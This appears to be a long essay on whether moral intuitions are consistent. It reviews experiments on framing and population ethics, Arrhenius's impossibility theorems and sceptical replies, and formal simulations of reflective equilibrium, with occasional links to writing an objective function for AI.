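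Wording also affects some readers more than others. *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments* describes an experiment on the Tulsa Race Massacre with participants from Oklahoma and the United Kingdom. The way the text assigned blame had no overall effect on people's judgments, but it did affect participants who already knew about the massacre, so their knowledge did not protect them from framing.

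### Bread, foul smells and clean hands

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) claim that our moral judgments depend significantly on whether we can smell freshly baked bread, whether someone has released a foul spray too faint to notice, and whether we feel clean. The evidence for this has since become much weaker.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 studies of whether disgust from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell or a film clip, makes moral judgments harsher. The average effect was only d = 0.11, and it disappeared after they corrected for unpublished studies. Smells and tastes seemed to have a larger effect than pictures, but fewer of the studies used smells or tastes.

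Early studies disagreed about how cleanliness affects moral judgment. Muehlhauser and Helm cite a 2010 study in which feeling clean made people judge others more harshly. Two years earlier, Simone Schnall and colleagues had reported the opposite, based on two experiments with about 40 people each. In 2014, David Johnson and colleagues repeated both of Schnall's experiments using the original materials and several times as many participants, and found no effect in either. The study that Muehlhauser and Helm cite on pleasant smells measured people's task performance and willingness to help, not their moral judgments.

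Other research on subtle influences has a similar pattern. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study in which the smell of a cleaning product affected the moral judgments of philosophers and non-philosophers in opposite directions. The difference between the groups could be real, but chance would also often produce such a result.

Knobe (2025) recalls in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that researchers used to treat both kinds of effect as evidence that barely noticeable factors sway people's judgments. The post's title is a fair summary of the evidence on moral judgment, since the wording of a question can change people's answers but the smell of the room probably doesn't.

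Distracting or rushing people also seems to matter less than psychologists once thought. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 results from 14,003 participants who judged whether to sacrifice some people to save others. Some had to answer quickly, some did another task at the same time, and some were already mentally tired. The psychologist Joshua Greene's theory predicts that people who can't think carefully will be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The average effect was in that direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

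### Do people care how many victims there are?

In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. People told that 2,000 birds were at risk offered $80 on average. The average was $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000.

People can be almost as insensitive to the number of human lives. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than to save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. A function that adds up lives would give both the same value. People were probably responding to the proportion saved, though someone could defend the difference by saying that a camp is also worth saving as a community.

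A related finding has replicated less well. In a 2007 experiment, people who read about one named girl in need gave more than twice as much to charity as people who read statistics about millions. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with about a thousand participants, the girl's story made no detectable difference to donations.

Each person in the bird study saw only one of the three numbers (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000), and without another for comparison, it is hard to know whether 20,000 birds is a lot. Almost anyone who saw all three would agree that it is worse for more birds to die. The study therefore does not show that anyone thinks 200,000 dead birds are no worse than 2,000. People whose answers are inconsistent as a group may each have consistent views when they can compare the cases.

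### What do people think about populations?

Lucius Caviola and colleagues published nine experiments on population ethics in 2022, with 5,776 participants. Some of their questions are close to Arrhenius's conditions, though they did not present people with the conditions one by one.

Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. This conflicts with person-affecting views on which a new person's happiness can't make an outcome better, and gives some support to Dominance Addition, the condition that benefiting everyone and adding people with lives worth living does not make an outcome worse. But participants also preferred populations with higher average welfare, and the additions in Arrhenius's proof lower the average.

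Participants preferred populations with higher total welfare as well as those with higher average welfare. Someone can consistently care about both, as Ng's compromise theory shows, but must then accept that theory's other implications. In one experiment, participants judged that adding new suffering people to a world where everyone was already miserable made it better, provided that the newcomers suffered less than the rest. Average utilitarianism implies the same, because the newcomers raise the average. When the experimenters prompted participants to reflect, their preference for the better total became stronger, so at least some of them seem to have answered from a quick impression of the average.

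Participants also thought that a population needs more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall. This is hard to reconcile with a total that weights happiness and suffering equally, but a function could account for it by giving suffering more weight.

The experiments provide much less evidence about conditions such as Inequality Aversion and Non-Elitism, which involve tiny losses and enormous numbers of people. These would be difficult to test in a questionnaire, because someone who gives about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 may not react much to the difference between a million lives and a billion.

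### A test for consistent trade-offs

The strongest evidence that people can be consistent comes from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it was certain to win. It could fight the enemy army, which would kill millions of soldiers, or bomb civilians, which would make the enemy surrender sooner. Unlike the trolley problem, most scenarios allowed a compromise in which some civilians and some soldiers died.

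Guzmán and colleagues checked the answers for consistency using the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), a test that economists apply to what shoppers buy at different prices. Choosing an option shows that you find it at least as good as everything else on offer, and better than anything clearly worse than one of the options you turned down. Your choices violate the axiom if these comparisons form a chain that makes some option better than itself.

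Two of the war scenarios are enough for an example. Each option gives the number of deaths in millions.

| Scenario | Options |
|---|---|
| First | 0 civilians and 7 soldiers; 1 civilian and 4 soldiers; 2 civilians and 0 soldiers |
| Second | 0 civilians and 6 soldiers; 1 civilian and 4 soldiers; 2 civilians and 2 soldiers; 3 civilians and 0 soldiers |

Suppose you choose 1 and 4 in the first scenario. You have treated it as at least as good as 2 and 0, which was also available. Now 2 and 0 is better than 3 and 0, because a million fewer civilians die and no more soldiers do. So you should find 1 and 4 better than 3 and 0. If you then choose 3 and 0 in the second scenario, where 1 and 4 is available, you contradict yourself. No objective function that counts each death as bad could produce both choices. (The study counts lives saved instead of deaths, which makes these two choices inconsistent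 as well.)

Chains can also run through many scenarios. Each participant answered 21 scenarios in random order, so their answers could contain up to 152 violations. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite series of choices that satisfies the axiom could come from maximising a function that increases with each good. If a participant passes the test, their answers therefore fit some function of this kind.

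When neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, 71 percent of participants had no violations and 94 percent had seven or fewer. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. A stricter comparison used simulated participants who responded to the numbers as real people did on average, but whose answers came from a different real person in each scenario. Their median was 45.

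Someone can pass easily by always sparing every civilian or always saving every soldier. But most people chose a compromise at least once, and 59 percent of those who did so in this version of the war still had no violations. People would find it almost impossible to do that by remembering all their earlier answers and checking each new one against them, so Guzmán and colleagues argue that people have an intuitive way of weighing moral values and choosing the best balance.

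Participants also answered the scenarios a second time with one detail changed, so that either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war. Most people changed their answers. Consent is a good reason to treat people differently, so this is not a framing effect. It would be strange, though, to accept more deaths among civilians who opposed the war than among those who supported it, or more among conscripts than among volunteers. Sixty-nine percent of participants did neither in any scenario, compared with less than 1 percent of simulated participants.

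Guzmán and colleagues even fitted an objective function to the average answers. If c is the number of civilians spared and s the number of soldiers saved, in millions, it is close to

v = √(0.61c) + √(0.39s)

when nobody was willing. Suppose that 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers are at risk, and sparing each civilian costs 1.5 soldiers. Sparing every civilian then scores 1.56, saving every soldier scores 1.53, and sparing 2 million civilians while saving 3 million soldiers scores 2.19. If the soldiers had volunteered, the weight on civilians rises from 0.61 to 0.80, and the best option is to spare about 3 million civilians. The function describes an average, and many individual participants would have rejected its recommendations.

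Greene answered that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) respond that this misses their point that the compromises were consistent with each other. The dispute is about how people reach such judgments. The results themselves come from one kind of dilemma and from online participants who were paid a dollar for about 15 minutes. The scenarios stated every number and involved only two kinds of lives, so the trade-offs were much easier to see than in most moral problems.

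The consistency in these answers also doesn't have to come from a moral theory. *Goodness behind a wheel* studied how people judged behaviour in traffic simulations, and classified the participants as consequentialists, deontologists (who judge acts by rules and duties) or virtue ethicists. It found no clear evidence that these labels predicted participants' responses across the cases. Participants classed as consequentialists did not rate acts with good consequences noticeably higher than acts with bad ones.

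### Which conflicts survive careful wording?

Some inconsistent answers are just mistakes. Guzmán and colleagues took the answers of participants with no violations and changed one answer at random in each set. About 60 percent of the altered sets then had at least one violation. Asking the same question several times would reveal most of these mistakes, and people could correct them without giving up a principle.

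Framing effects are harder to remove, since warnings and extra time did little to reduce them in the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested. But nobody defends the view that saving exactly 200 people out of 600 is better than letting exactly 400 of them die. Once someone who judged the two differently sees that they are the same outcome, she has to change one of her answers, and she can do so without giving up any belief about right and wrong. She may still find it hard to know which answer to change.

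The difference between Push and Switch is more persistent. Even when Push came first, 55 percent of participants rated it worse than Switch. Like the judgments about the distant child and the drowning one, these judgments don't contradict each other by themselves. But someone who also believes that only the number of deaths matters is inconsistent, and rewording the cases wouldn't change that.

Temkin's three premises about pain conflict in the same way, even when he words them carefully. To find out how many people face such a conflict, an experimenter could ask each participant about every condition in an impossibility theorem, check that the answers were stable, and then show the participant the proof. The war scenarios can't measure this because none of them changes who will exist. A participant with no violations in all 21 scenarios could still accept all of Arrhenius's conditions.

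## Do impossibility theorems discredit moral intuitions?

A proof that five principles conflict shows that at least one of them is false. Each principle can be accepted or rejected, which gives 32 combinations, and the proof rules out only accepting all five. Arrhenius has described his strongest theorem as showing that at least one of "our" considered moral beliefs is false, but that follows only if we believe everything on his list.

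### Who accepts the whole list?

Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors declared in a 2021 paper that a theory of population can be adequate without avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. Moberger (2024) quotes this declaration in *Impossible Ethics* and counts it as rejecting the condition that rules the conclusion out. That goes slightly too far, since someone could sign the declaration and still think the Repugnant Conclusion is false. But anyone who signs it no longer treats avoiding the conclusion as a test that every theory must pass.

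Knutsson (2024) rejects other conditions. He thinks that welfare is never positive, so adding people can't make the world better and an empty world is the best possible one. Dominance Addition is about adding people with lives worth living, which he thinks can't exist. He also rejects General Non-Extreme Priority, because he thinks no number of people enjoying themselves more could make up for even slightly worsening one person's suffering. He therefore calls Arrhenius's theorems "non-issues" for his view.

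Knutsson's ranking is easy to write as an objective function that scores each population by the negative of its total suffering. This function resembles the instruction that led the genie to kill everyone painlessly, though Knutsson treats what people are permitted to do as a separate question.

Few people will agree with Knutsson, since the participants in Caviola's experiments thought it good to create happy people. But Arrhenius has written that everyone seems to accept his conditions, and Knutsson clearly doesn't. Knutsson also suspects that the people who choose to write about population ethics are those who find it unsolved, and that reviewers are kinder to papers that share their intuitions. He has no figures for this, but the worry is fair, since hardly anyone except specialists has examined the conditions.

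### The sceptical argument

Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, observed that a moral view arguably has to be consistent to be justified, so his theorems seem to imply that no moral view can be justified. He saw three options: give up one of the theorems' conditions, become a sceptic about morality, or explain why the theorems don't matter for justification. He could accept neither of the first two and had no proposal for the third.

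The sceptic's inference is incomplete, because a theory that drops one condition and keeps the rest is consistent. To show that nobody could be justified in believing such a theory, the sceptic must also argue that the dropped condition had as much support as the others.

In a later book manuscript, which Moberger quotes, Arrhenius describes an argument meant to fill the gap. Philosophers have examined the intuitions behind the conditions about as carefully as anyone can. If at least one of those intuitions is false anyway, why trust ones that have had less scrutiny, such as the intuition that Ana should keep her promise to Ben? Arrhenius doesn't endorse the argument, but he thinks it needs an answer.

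Parfit suggested to Arrhenius that we could "quarantine" the doubt, so that it affects only comparisons between populations of different sizes. Moral theories also have trouble with infinite amounts of welfare, and nobody distrusts them about ordinary cases for that reason. Arrhenius replied that infinity is hard to understand and intuitions about it are notoriously unreliable, whereas a larger finite population is easy to understand. He added that a quarantine would be only half a solution, because a vast number of decisions affect how many people will exist. He is right that a quarantine needs a reason. Part of the reason may be that people can understand a large number without responding to it, as did those who offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

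### When does a conflict discredit a whole set of beliefs?

Moberger begins with a case in which scepticism would be reasonable. If someone proved that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 can't both be true, we would start to doubt our arithmetical intuitions in general. Why would a conflict between these two beliefs be so damaging?

The beliefs must be equally compelling as well as carefully examined. Even after examination, one belief may be weaker than the others and rest on different considerations, in which case we can give it up and keep the rest.

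A set of beliefs can be inconsistent even when almost all of them are true. Imagine a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and our grounds are equally good for every ticket. These beliefs can't all be true, because one ticket will win. But someone who holds all of them is wrong about only one ticket in a trillion, so the inconsistency gives her no reason to distrust her judgment about them.

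Moberger explains the difference by how conclusive our reasons seemed. We knew all along that any given ticket might win, but we thought the reasons for believing that 1 + 1 = 2 were conclusive. When a ticket wins, we understand why our belief about it was false, whereas if arithmetic failed, we would have no idea what had gone wrong. The number of beliefs doesn't explain the difference, because we would be just as alarmed by a proof that the million sums from 1 + 1 = 2 up to 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 conflict. Moberger concludes that a conflict discredits judgments of a whole kind only if the conflicting beliefs have survived scrutiny, are equally compelling and seemed to rest on conclusive reasons.

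He then argues that the conditions about populations don't meet this standard. His main example is another of Arrhenius's theorems, which combines Egalitarian Dominance and Inequality Aversion with three further conditions:

- Non-Extreme Priority: enough excellent lives, together with one life slightly worse than nothing, are at least as good as the same number of lives barely worth living.
- Non-Sadism: adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding any number with lives worse than nothing.
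- Quality Addition: whoever already exists, adding some population of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any population of lives barely worth living.

Average utilitarians have to reject Non-Sadism, and total utilitarians have to reject Quality Addition. Both theories may be false, but neither is as obviously false as 1 + 1 = 3. Moberger thinks we would not be dumbfounded if Quality Addition turned out to be false. We would suppose that we had failed to imagine very large numbers, or had wrongly imagined what a life barely worth living is like.

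This seems right about the conditions, but the lottery example is less reassuring than it looks. We know how reliable our beliefs about the tickets are because we can count the tickets, but we can't count the true moral intuitions. The number of beliefs also matters more than Moberger's example suggests. If there were only two tickets and someone believed that each would lose, half of those beliefs would be false. If five conditions conflict, at least 20 percent of them are false, though Arrhenius picked them because they conflict, so they are hardly a fair sample of moral intuitions. Moberger shows that conflicting beliefs can still be reliable, but not that moral intuitions are, so a sceptic who doubted them before hearing about the theorems can go on doubting them.

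### Principles that are nearly true

The conditions cover every possible population, so a single strange exception would make one of them false. Moberger compares them with Newton's mechanics, which is false but nearly true. Its failure didn't show that scientific reasoning is generally unreliable, or that people can't tell whether an apple will fall. In the same way, a false condition might hold almost everywhere, and we could still trust our judgment when we compare the population of Sweden today with its population during the Black Death in 1350. (Particularists, who deny that morality depends on principles, would expect the conditions to have exceptions.)

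But a sceptic can restate the conflict without any principles. The short proof leads from A, where lives are excellent, through Mixed and Twos to Threes, where every life is barely worth living. Someone might make each comparison in the proof directly and also judge that A is at least as good as Threes. Each judgment is about one pair of populations, and if "better" is transitive, they can't all be true. Arrhenius has described the intuitions behind his theorems as intuitions about particular cases.

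So we can't defend our view of Sweden by distinguishing principles from particular judgments. A safer defense is that the Swedish comparison is easy, because total and average utilitarianism agree about it. Sweden has more people now than in 1350, and they have better lives. The two theories may disagree about whether a country should accept a lower average standard of living to have a larger population, and the theorems are a good reason to be less sure of our intuitions about that.

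### Would the doubt spread to free will?

Moberger also warns that the sceptical argument would apply to most of philosophy. He takes an example from Peter van Inwagen, who uses "free will" to mean the ability either to perform an act or to refrain from it. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. These five claims are inconsistent:

1. Free will is incompatible with determinism.
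2. Free will is incompatible with indeterminism, because adding chance wouldn't give anyone control.
3. If free will is incompatible with both, it does not exist.
4. If free will does not exist, neither does moral responsibility.
5. Moral responsibility exists.

Moberger thinks these claims are at least as compelling as the population conditions. Philosophers have responded by trying to work out which claim is false. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample to the fourth claim, though he wasn't trying to save the subject from scepticism. Similar conflicts arise about personal identity and the relation between mind and body.

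Moberger admits that this comparison doesn't identify a false premise in the sceptical argument. It only makes the conclusion harder to accept, and some people will accept it anyway. Philosophers have argued about free will for centuries, so it is not absurd to distrust everyone's intuitions about it. Moberger thinks we can rarely be as confident of a philosophical position as of a well-established scientific theory. But people who find free will baffling rarely doubt that the serial killer Ted Bundy was responsible for his murders. Similarly, someone can find the population theorems baffling and still be sure that it is wrong to push the stranger off the footbridge.

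### Turning a theorem against its weakest condition

Anyone who accepts four of five conflicting conditions can use them as premises in an argument against the fifth. Moberger argues against Quality Addition in this way. The argument is valid, but so is the argument against Non-Sadism that uses Quality Addition as a premise. Which one should persuade us depends on how confident we were in each condition before we saw the proof.

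Suppose we initially give one condition a probability of p, and give all five being true a probability of P. Once we learn that they are not all true, the condition's probability should become (p − P)/(1 − P). If we treat the conditions as independent, P is the product of their five initial probabilities.

| Confidence before the proof | Confidence after the proof |
|---|---|
| 95% in each of the five | 78% in each |
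| 99% in four, 80% in the fifth | 96% in the four, 14% in the fifth |
| 90% in four, 85% in the fifth | 77% in the four, 66% in the fifth |

In the first row, the proof lowers our confidence in every condition without giving us a reason to drop any particular one. In the second, it is a strong argument against the weakest condition. In the third, the weakest condition is still more likely to be true than false, because we had more confidence in it than in the other four taken together. Moberger makes the same point without numbers, and he doesn't claim to have settled how Quality Addition compares with the rest. The exact figures mean little, because the conditions are probably not independent and one mistake about very large numbers could affect several of them.

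The argument begs the question when a premise has no support apart from the conclusion. Suppose a total utilitarian argues against Quality Addition and defends Inequality Aversion by saying that helping enough badly off people raises total welfare. He is then relying on the theory that his opponent rejects. He would do better to say that the badly off have a stronger claim to help, which his opponent may also believe. The argument is useless against Knutsson, who denies Non-Extreme Priority and so never had to choose which condition to drop.

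### Would a conflict show that there are no moral truths?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. Jeff McMahan wrote in 2013 that the problems of population ethics seem to him the greatest challenge to realism, because every complete and coherent theory may have implications that we find intolerable. Shelly Kagan suggested to Temkin that the inconsistencies would be easier to accept if morality were just a tool, since the best tool might be inconsistent. Proverbs are a bit like this, since "many hands make light work" and "too many cooks spoil the broth" conflict but are both useful. Temkin reports that neither he nor Kagan is prepared to give up realism for this reason.

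Moral realists don't claim that all our moral beliefs are true, so if five conditions conflict, they can say that at least one is false and that we may not know which. McMahan's worry is harder for them to answer. Physics also has implications that people find incredible, but physicists can point to experiments. If intuitions are our main evidence about morality, a realist who says that the moral truth is intolerable has to explain how anyone could recognise it.

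Moberger doesn't answer McMahan and Kagan separately, because he thinks their challenge depends on more specific ones. One of these is non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are emotions or other attitudes rather than beliefs. Arrhenius suggested that his theorems might give non-cognitivism some support. Attitudes can't contradict each other as beliefs do, though it can be impossible to act on all of them. Since hardly anyone will have to choose between the populations in the proofs, a non-cognitivist could worry less about the conflict.

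Moberger thinks this sounds like wishful thinking, since a view isn't more likely to be true because it would spare us a worry. He adds that puzzles about teleportation reveal conflicts in our ideas about personal identity without making it harder to tell who is who in everyday life, and few would conclude that beliefs about identity are really emotions. Both replies seem correct. Kagan's suggestion also has a practical drawback, because nobody can maximise an inconsistent tool as an objective function, even if people can use it well when they know when to set it aside.

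### Is the concept of goodness incoherent?

Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments are attempts to state truths, but think all these attempts fail. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* (Cowie 2022) bases an error theory on Arrhenius's strongest impossibility theorem. Henry Sidgwick had a similar fear in 1874. He found egoism and utilitarianism equally self-evident, and thought the whole system of moral beliefs would fall if nobody could resolve the contradiction between them.

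It is hard to get from one false principle to the conclusion that no moral claim is true. Cowie considers two ways of doing this and rejects both. The first is to argue that the conditions are as secure as 1 + 1 = 2, so if we don't know them, we have no moral knowledge at all. But there could still be moral truths that we don't know. The second is to argue that the conditions explain all other moral truths. They seem too specific for that, and even if we ordinarily treat them that way, we could be mistaken.

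Cowie's own argument builds on a 2014 proposal by Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau that some moral claims are conceptual truths, such as the claim that humiliating people simply for pleasure is wrong in at least one respect. They list four signs of a conceptual truth: it is necessary if it is true at all; rejecting it suggests that a person is using some other concept; denying it baffles competent speakers; and we can know it just by understanding it. Cowie thinks that all of Arrhenius's conditions are good candidates for conceptual truths. If he is right, nothing can meet all the requirements of the concept "better", so one population cannot be better than another, just as a square cannot be round.

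Claims that contradict each other can't all be true, so they can't all be conceptual truths. Cowie deals with this by making the claims conditional. The concept of God includes benevolence, but it follows only that if God exists, he is benevolent. In the same way, if anything is better than anything else, then all five conditions hold. Since they can't all hold, nothing is better than anything else.

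This argument is valid, but it requires all five conditions to be part of the concept. Moberger points out that total and average utilitarians each reject one of them, and it would be odd to refute either theory by explaining what "better" means. Cowie can reply that understanding a concept only puts people in a position to see such truths, and a bad theory can prevent them from doing so. But the defender of any disputed principle could say this about her opponents. Cowie also concedes that the four signs are unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already think there are moral truths of this kind.

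Moberger has two more objections. First, the error theory implies that torturing someone for fun isn't wrong in any respect, and we are surely more confident that this is wrong than that a controversial theory about concepts is true. Second, if Arrhenius's conditions are conceptual truths, van Inwagen's five claims about free will seem to have an equally good claim to be conceptual truths, so the argument would extend to free will too.

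Cowie doubts that we can escape by giving up a condition, but his example is Egalitarian Dominance, which is probably the hardest one to give up. Weak Quality Addition is a more natural choice, and rejecting it is much less drastic than denying that anything is better than anything else. Cowie draws his conclusion only on the assumption that the conditions are inconsistent and are conceptual truths. He also allows that it may cover only goodness and badness, which could leave Ana's duty to Ben unaffected.

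In 2023 Cowie defended error theory differently, granting that it has terrible implications but claiming that other views are not much better off. He argues that anyone who believes in moral truths has to accept some very counterintuitive ones. Cowie describes rejecting Egalitarian Dominance as accepting that making everyone better off is never an improvement. Kahn replies in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory* (2025) that it only means accepting that the principle has at least one exception. Kahn also doubts that ordinary people have any intuitions about such principles, whereas nearly everyone is sure that the Holocaust was wrong. Caviola's results suggest that people do have some intuitions about populations, though surely weaker ones.

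Kahn's best objection is that an error theorist rejects every moral claim, and so also gives up whichever condition a realist has to give up. Cowie answers that realists must also accept unwelcome claims, such as the claim that we may push a man in front of a trolley, which error theorists need not accept. But error theorists have to accept that it is not the case that pushing him is wrong, which most people will find about as bad.

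Another way out that Cowie considers is to replace the word "good" with a new word, "good*", whose definition includes only mutually consistent conditions. Anyone who writes an objective function for populations could describe her work as defining "good*". Cowie doesn't think this solves the original problem, though he finds it hard to say why. One difficulty is that the function's author still has to decide which condition to leave out of the definition, and if she cares which populations are better, she will want to leave out a false one.

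## Can reflection make a person's moral judgments consistent?

Anyone who accepts every condition in an impossibility theorem has to give up at least one. Moral philosophers usually choose which by a method called reflective equilibrium. You start with your considered judgments and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, you revise whichever you find less convincing, and you continue until your principles and judgments agree. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference. Rawls later brought it into ethics and named it.

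Suppose Ana accepts three claims about the drowning child and the distant one:

- It is wrong to let the drowning child die to save five dollars.
- It is permissible to keep the five dollars that would have saved the distant child.
- A child's distance from you makes no difference to whether you must save her.

If the two cases differ only in distance, these claims can't all be true. Ana could adopt the principle that you must always give up five dollars to save a child's life. That explains the first and third claims, and she drops the second. Or she could adopt the principle that you must do so only when the child is nearby, which explains the first two claims, and drop the third. Either way she ends up with one principle and loses one judgment. (She could also decide that nobody ever has to spend five dollars on a child's life, but few people would be tempted by that.)

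In narrow reflective equilibrium, Ana looks for principles that match the judgments she began with and makes only small changes, which won't break the tie. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. She may change nearly all her moral views as a result.

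A theory about why distance seems to matter could break the tie, but Daniels required such a theory to have independent support. If Ana's only reason to believe that people have stronger duties to their neighbours is that she feels free to keep the five dollars, the theory gives her no new reason to keep the money.

### The price of consistency

Consistency by itself is easy to achieve. Ana could drop all three claims, and a person with no moral judgments never contradicts herself. Critics quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out that someone who starts out convinced that morality requires killing at random could also find principles that fit that belief. Two more useful questions are how much a person has to give up to become consistent, and whether she could just as well have reached a different consistent set of judgments.

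*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model that helps with both questions. The model has a fixed list of sentences and a set of valid arguments that connect them. A position is any set of sentences from the list or their negations. At each moment, a simulated person has two positions. Her commitments are the sentences she accepts, and her theory is a set of principles. Her commitments may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, though she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her theory must be fully consistent.

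Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, measure how well she is doing. N is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

- Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. It is 1 − (m/N)², where m goes up by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each thing the theory implies that she hasn't accepted.
- Systematicity measures how much the theory gets out of a few principles. It is 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², where p is the number of principles and q is the number of sentences that follow from them, including the principles themselves.
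- Faithfulness measures how close she has stayed to her starting point. It is 1 − (d/N)², where d is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The overall score is a weighted average of the three. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) uses weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Ana's list has five sentences, her three claims and the two principles. If she adopts either principle and accepts everything that follows from it, account and systematicity are both 1, and faithfulness is 1 − (1/5)² = 0.96. Her overall score is 0.55 + 0.35 + 0.096 = 0.996 with either principle. To score higher, she would have to keep all three claims, and no consistent theory fits all three.

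The simulated person revises her theory and her commitments in turn, each time choosing whatever gives the highest overall score and breaking ties at random. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends. It can stop before reaching a state with the highest possible score, because each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. In 500 runs from random starting points, 95 percent reached such a state. In 75 percent of those, the theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else, which guarantees that the commitments are consistent. With random weights, the figures were 88 and 65 percent.

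In one of their examples, the initial commitments contained a contradiction, and the process removed it by dropping the commitment that fit worst with the rest. Another example, like Ana's, had two equally good final states.

### Losing a judgment that conflicted with nothing

Reflection in this model can also reverse a judgment that was consistent with a person's other judgments. Freivogel gives an example with three consistent initial commitments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley from five people onto one, and a bystander must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five. The list also includes the principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This principle implies the verdicts about the judge and the push, but it forbids diverting the trolley. The process adopts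 the principle and reverses the verdict about diverting.

That final state scores 0.994 by the formulas above. Keeping all three verdicts as separate principles scores 0.913, because a theory with three principles is less systematic. The three separate verdicts would outscore the single principle only if faithfulness counted more than four times as much as systematicity.

A person who thinks it is fine to divert the trolley might reasonably refuse to give up that judgment for a tidier theory. The model can't determine whether she is right, because its result depends on weights that someone has to choose. It also treats every commitment as equally firm, although Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to add different strengths. Someone who was very sure about diverting and only mildly attracted to the general principle could then keep her verdict.

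*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* tested four versions of the model and found that their behaviour depended crucially on the details. In some versions, the scores fall by the same amount for every mismatch instead of by a growing amount. According to the report's *Summary*, if account has more weight than faithfulness in these versions, the theory and the commitments always match exactly in the best states. This is because dropping a commitment that the theory doesn't imply lowers faithfulness by one unit and raises account by one unit, which always improves the overall score. In these versions, a person can therefore guarantee consistency by caring more about having a theory that fits her commitments than about keeping her earlier ones.

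*Probabilifying reflective equilibrium* (2024) defines reflective equilibrium in terms of probabilities and gets a similar guarantee, that anyone in equilibrium accepts only claims that are consistent with each other. Neither result will satisfy critics who say "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that the method may only make a person's starting beliefs consistent. Freivogel discusses this objection in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*

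### Do different people end up in the same place?

Freivogel ran 26,000 simulations with randomly generated arguments and starting points. In 13,621 of them, the simulated person could reach a "full equilibrium", a best state in which theory and commitments match exactly. About 77 percent of these simulations had only one full equilibrium. The others had several, so two people with identical starting points could end up disagreeing.

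People with different starting points agreed less often. Among 2,444 pairs in which each person had a single full equilibrium, 648 pairs, or 27 percent, shared it. But in a larger set of pairs, the share whose commitments could all be true together rose from 7 percent at the start of reflection to 31 percent at the end. Part of this rise occurred because a person who contradicts herself can't be consistent with anybody else, and reflection removes her own contradictions first.

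Freivogel also tried all 2,186 possible starting points with each of 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria. So reflection rules out most combinations of views. But for every sentence on the list, some starting points led to accepting it and others to rejecting it.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are more pessimistic. Their simulated people consider cases one at a time, as readers of philosophy do. When an intuition conflicts with a person's rule, she can ignore the intuition, change the rule, make it stricter or looser, or come back to the case later. The model guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium, but when ten people started with different rules and had little in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria.

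People who began with the same rule and the same intuitions could still end up disagreeing, because they resolved conflicts in different ways. Having more intuitions increased the disagreement, since each one was another chance to make a different choice. Groups came close to full agreement only when they shared nearly everything, including the order in which they considered the cases.

Unlike real people, these simulated people never talk to each other and can't reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, so the model probably exaggerates how much the order matters. But the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments could reconsider their opinions, and the order of the trolley cases still affected their verdicts.

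The philosopher T. M. Scanlon isn't troubled by the lack of a single result. If two people reach different equilibria, he suggests, they should find the point where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. This is a sensible way to handle a disagreement between friends, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether the distant child's life is worth five dollars in order to write an objective function.

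### What if a judgment comes from a bad source?

Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses this case, inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, to explain debunking arguments. Such an argument claims that a moral judgment came from a source unrelated to whether it is true, such as natural selection or a known bias.

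This could break Ana's tie. For most of human history, people could help only those near them, so we would probably feel that distance matters whether or not it does. If that is why she believes her second claim, she has a reason to drop it and keep the third.

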